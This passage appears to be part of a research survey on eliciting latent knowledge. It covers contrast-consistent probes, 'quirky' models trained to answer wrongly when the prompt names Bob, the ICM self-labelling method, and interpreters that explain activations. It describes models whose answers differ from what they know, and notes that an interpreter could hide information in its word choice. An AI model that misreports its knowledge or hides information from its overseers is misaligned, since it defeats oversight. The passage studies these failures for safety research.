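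In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and attributed a random opinion to her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only if the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In the experiment closest to a human simulator, the model had to choose a text's topic after seeing examples of Alice's answers. Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The model was not told her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. They behaved like a reporter that is right wherever a person is right and repeats that person's mistakes. Two simpler unsupervised methods still gave accurate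 answers in this test.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not track anyone's beliefs. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, for instance, a probe could detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used. The probe would still have failed to find knowledge, but its failure would be weaker evidence that the model contains a ready-made simulation of Alice.

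They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA doesn't use the rule about negation, yet it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would be expected to. The rule therefore seems to contribute little, and both methods mostly find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

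Researchers could add more rules, for example that beliefs about "A and B" must be consistent with beliefs about A. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to eliminate silly features like "Banana" but not features representing other people's beliefs, which mostly obey the same rules. Burns had suggested that only a few features would satisfy the rules, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

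### Probes on models that err on cue

Researchers can look for a model's knowledge more easily if they know that it differs from the model's answers. Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" language models for which this is true. The models make errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice". In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 78 as the sum of 23 and 45. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve kinds of question.

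They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Because Alice's answers are correct, the training data fit two rules equally well, "report the correct answer" and "report what the model is about to output", but the two rules give different answers on Bob's questions.

A probe that had learned Bob's errors had an AUROC of 0.53 on his hard questions, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on the truth scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89%. It used labels, but only for questions that people could check.

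The unsupervised probes did worse. CCS closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is its intended use. A method based on PCA fell from 54% to 36%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. However, they rarely learned to predict the model's output instead of the truth, which probes trained on labels sometimes did in the later layers of the network.

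The choice of layer also matters for ARC's proposals. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that gave nearly the best results on the type of question used in training, a rule developers could apply without knowing the answers to hard questions. Its success gives some support to the penalty on late reading, because the middle layers represented the correct answer even when the later ones were preparing Bob's. But a viewer's belief about a scene may be available much earlier than Bob's answer, as in the example of the robber who tampers first.

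The set-up makes honest probing easier because the models had learned a great deal about sums and cities before the researchers taught them Bob's mistakes, and the extra training changed the weights very little. A simple way to learn those mistakes is to keep the old knowledge and change only the output. A model that learned from the beginning to produce human errors might never learn to compute the correct answers. When the researchers trained all the weights, the best probe's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model, so this change alone did not remove the effect.

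Bob also follows short, artificial rules. The questions are about familiar things, so no probe had to translate an unfamiliar concept. A good score shows that a probe isn't imitating Bob, but it could still be reporting what a well-informed person would say.

### A model that labels its own data

The best unsupervised results so far come from a method that doesn't use probes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label a set of examples itself and then trained it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

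$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I.$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, $I$ counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two claims, each followed by its reverse: that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. If the four labels are false, true, false and true, they all express the same idea of harmlessness. To use invented numbers, the model might give each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, so the log probabilities would add up to $4\ln0.9\approx-0.4$. If the labels favour honesty but also cheating, the model might have to guess, and the total would be $4\ln0.5\approx-2.8$. Labelling everything "true" could also be easy to predict, but each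 claim would then contradict its reverse.

Thousands of examples have too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck on early mistakes.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels. For the first three tasks it also gives the best result for CCS.

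| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognising true answers despite common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog authors is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | – |

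These results are evidence against some kinds of human simulator but not others. When the task was to judge which reply is better, the answers used for scoring were majority votes of four people, so beating ordinary human labels meant predicting the human majority more accurately, which a human simulator would do well. The result on misconceptions is at least evidence that the model isn't imitating a person who believes common myths.

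The blog task is the most interesting for ELK. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time, so a reporter that simulated them would have done much worse than 79.7%. The model detected something in the text that these people couldn't, and reported it without being given any correct labels. However, somebody could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender, and "male" is a familiar concept, so nothing had to be translated into human terms.

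Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on labels with the same number of random errors. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, errors that the student could predict did more harm than random ones. The results may differ because the weak-to-strong errors came from a different model. ICM's errors come from the model that learns from them, so they may fit what it already believes, as Wen and colleagues suspect.

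They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another AI model gave those scores, so they don't show whether either assistant reported things that the scoring model couldn't see.

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at identifying the poems this person would prefer, because the model's idea of a good poem gives no special weight to the sun. They say ICM finds only concepts that are "salient" to the model.

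For ELK it would be worse if the wrong concept were salient. Labels for what people believe about the vault's scenes can be as coherent and free of contradictions as labels for what happened, so ICM would choose whichever set the model could predict more confidently. The word "true" in the prompt may push the model towards the right concept, but a model that learned the word from human writing might associate it with what people would call true.

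### When another feature stands out more

In early 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this danger on ordinary language tasks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried unsupervised methods as well as probes trained on a much easier task. In place of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute, in which the model labels examples and then relabels them with its own earlier labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that this method's labels are about as accurate as ICM's.

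In one test, a model had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The character's opinion therefore affected accuracy much more than the changes of style did, which adds to the concern about human simulators.

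The researchers also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. In a similar test with online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but most methods detected general toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The relative of ICM was the exception, though it had failed on the political statements.

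The cases developers most want to catch may also be rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75 AUROC at separating safe commands from malicious ones. A probe trained only on simple size comparisons scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion. The methods were also overconfident about questions without a factual answer, giving political value judgements scores about as extreme as those for mathematics.

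Canavan and colleagues tried to do better by combining many probes, or by adding labels from an easy task to an unsupervised loss. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. One likely reason is that labels rule out a distracting feature only if it differs from the truth in the labelled examples. Labels for size comparisons, for example, don't stop a probe from tracking political leaning.

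The experiments left out all methods that retrain the model, so they don't show whether ICM would fail in the same way. But they show that a method's good average on standard tests guarantees little. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed, because people would use such a method where they have no answers to check it against.

### Interpreting the model instead of asking it

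Researchers could also study the network's internals until they understand how it represents the diamond, and then read off the answer. Christiano and colleagues think this is closely related to training a reporter. In the easiest case, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room. Even then, a researcher might mistakenly pick a neuron that represents whether a human thinks the diamond is there, but the neuron's connections could reveal the mistake. For instance, a neuron for the diamond should affect the light that reaches the lens, while a neuron for the viewer's belief should depend on the footage.

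The hard case is a severe ontology mismatch, where "the diamond is in the room" is a very complicated function of the predictor's state. An interpreter then has to search a huge space of functions. Some of these work out what a viewer would conclude from the predicted footage, even if the predictor contains no model of viewers. The interpreter can then build the human concept from scratch instead of finding it in the predictor.

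In the Game of Life example, a set of labels would help little. The honest definitions of five kinds of object with a million cells each took 5,000,000 bits, so there are $2^{5{,}000{,}000}$ candidates of that length. Even if each of 1,000 correct labels eliminated half of the remaining candidates, $2^{4{,}999{,}000}$ would be left. Researchers would have to choose among them by checking whether interpretations of different parts of the network fit together, and which interpretation requires the least invention. ARC had considered the same consistency checks and regularisers for reporters. Anyone who could define them completely would have a plausible solution to ELK, whether for training a reporter or for interpreting a network.

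Restricting interpreters to simple functions avoids part of the problem. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it can't reproduce a person's reasoning and can report a human's belief only if the model has already computed that belief. But it also can't translate a complicated concept. If the model has no simple representation of the diamond, a probe trained on easy scenes may instead track a representation of the picture on the screen.

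Newer interpreters produce whole sentences, so they can express much more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that learns to describe activations in words without human explanations to copy. As in the most popular family of entries in ARC's prize contest, the text has to contain enough information to reconstruct the activations, so in the worst case the interpreter could hide that information in its choice of words.

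How much this matters in practice depends on how complicated the right interpretation is, and for present models it often looks simple. Burns and colleagues could often find a direction that separated true from false by taking the one along which the paired activations differed most. Linear probes trained on correct labels recovered the truth from Mallen and colleagues' models almost as well when Bob was answering as when Alice was. In the larger model, the probe trained on size comparisons even transferred to malicious commands. These methods should not have worked so well if the right interpretation usually took millions of bits to specify.

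But these tests mostly concern concepts that people already have. A language model could represent the truth of ordinary sentences along a single direction and still represent some strange fact about transistors in a form unconnected to those sentences. That direction might also represent what a well-informed writer would assert, because such writers produced much of the text the model learned from.

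For now, the main practical difficulty seems to be that truth is one of many simple features, and a few good labels could largely solve this. If there were 1,000 candidate features and each question split the remaining ones evenly, ten correct answers would narrow them to one. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on correct labels worked well despite Alice, though no labels can rule out that a probe is tracking the labeler's beliefs rather than the truth.
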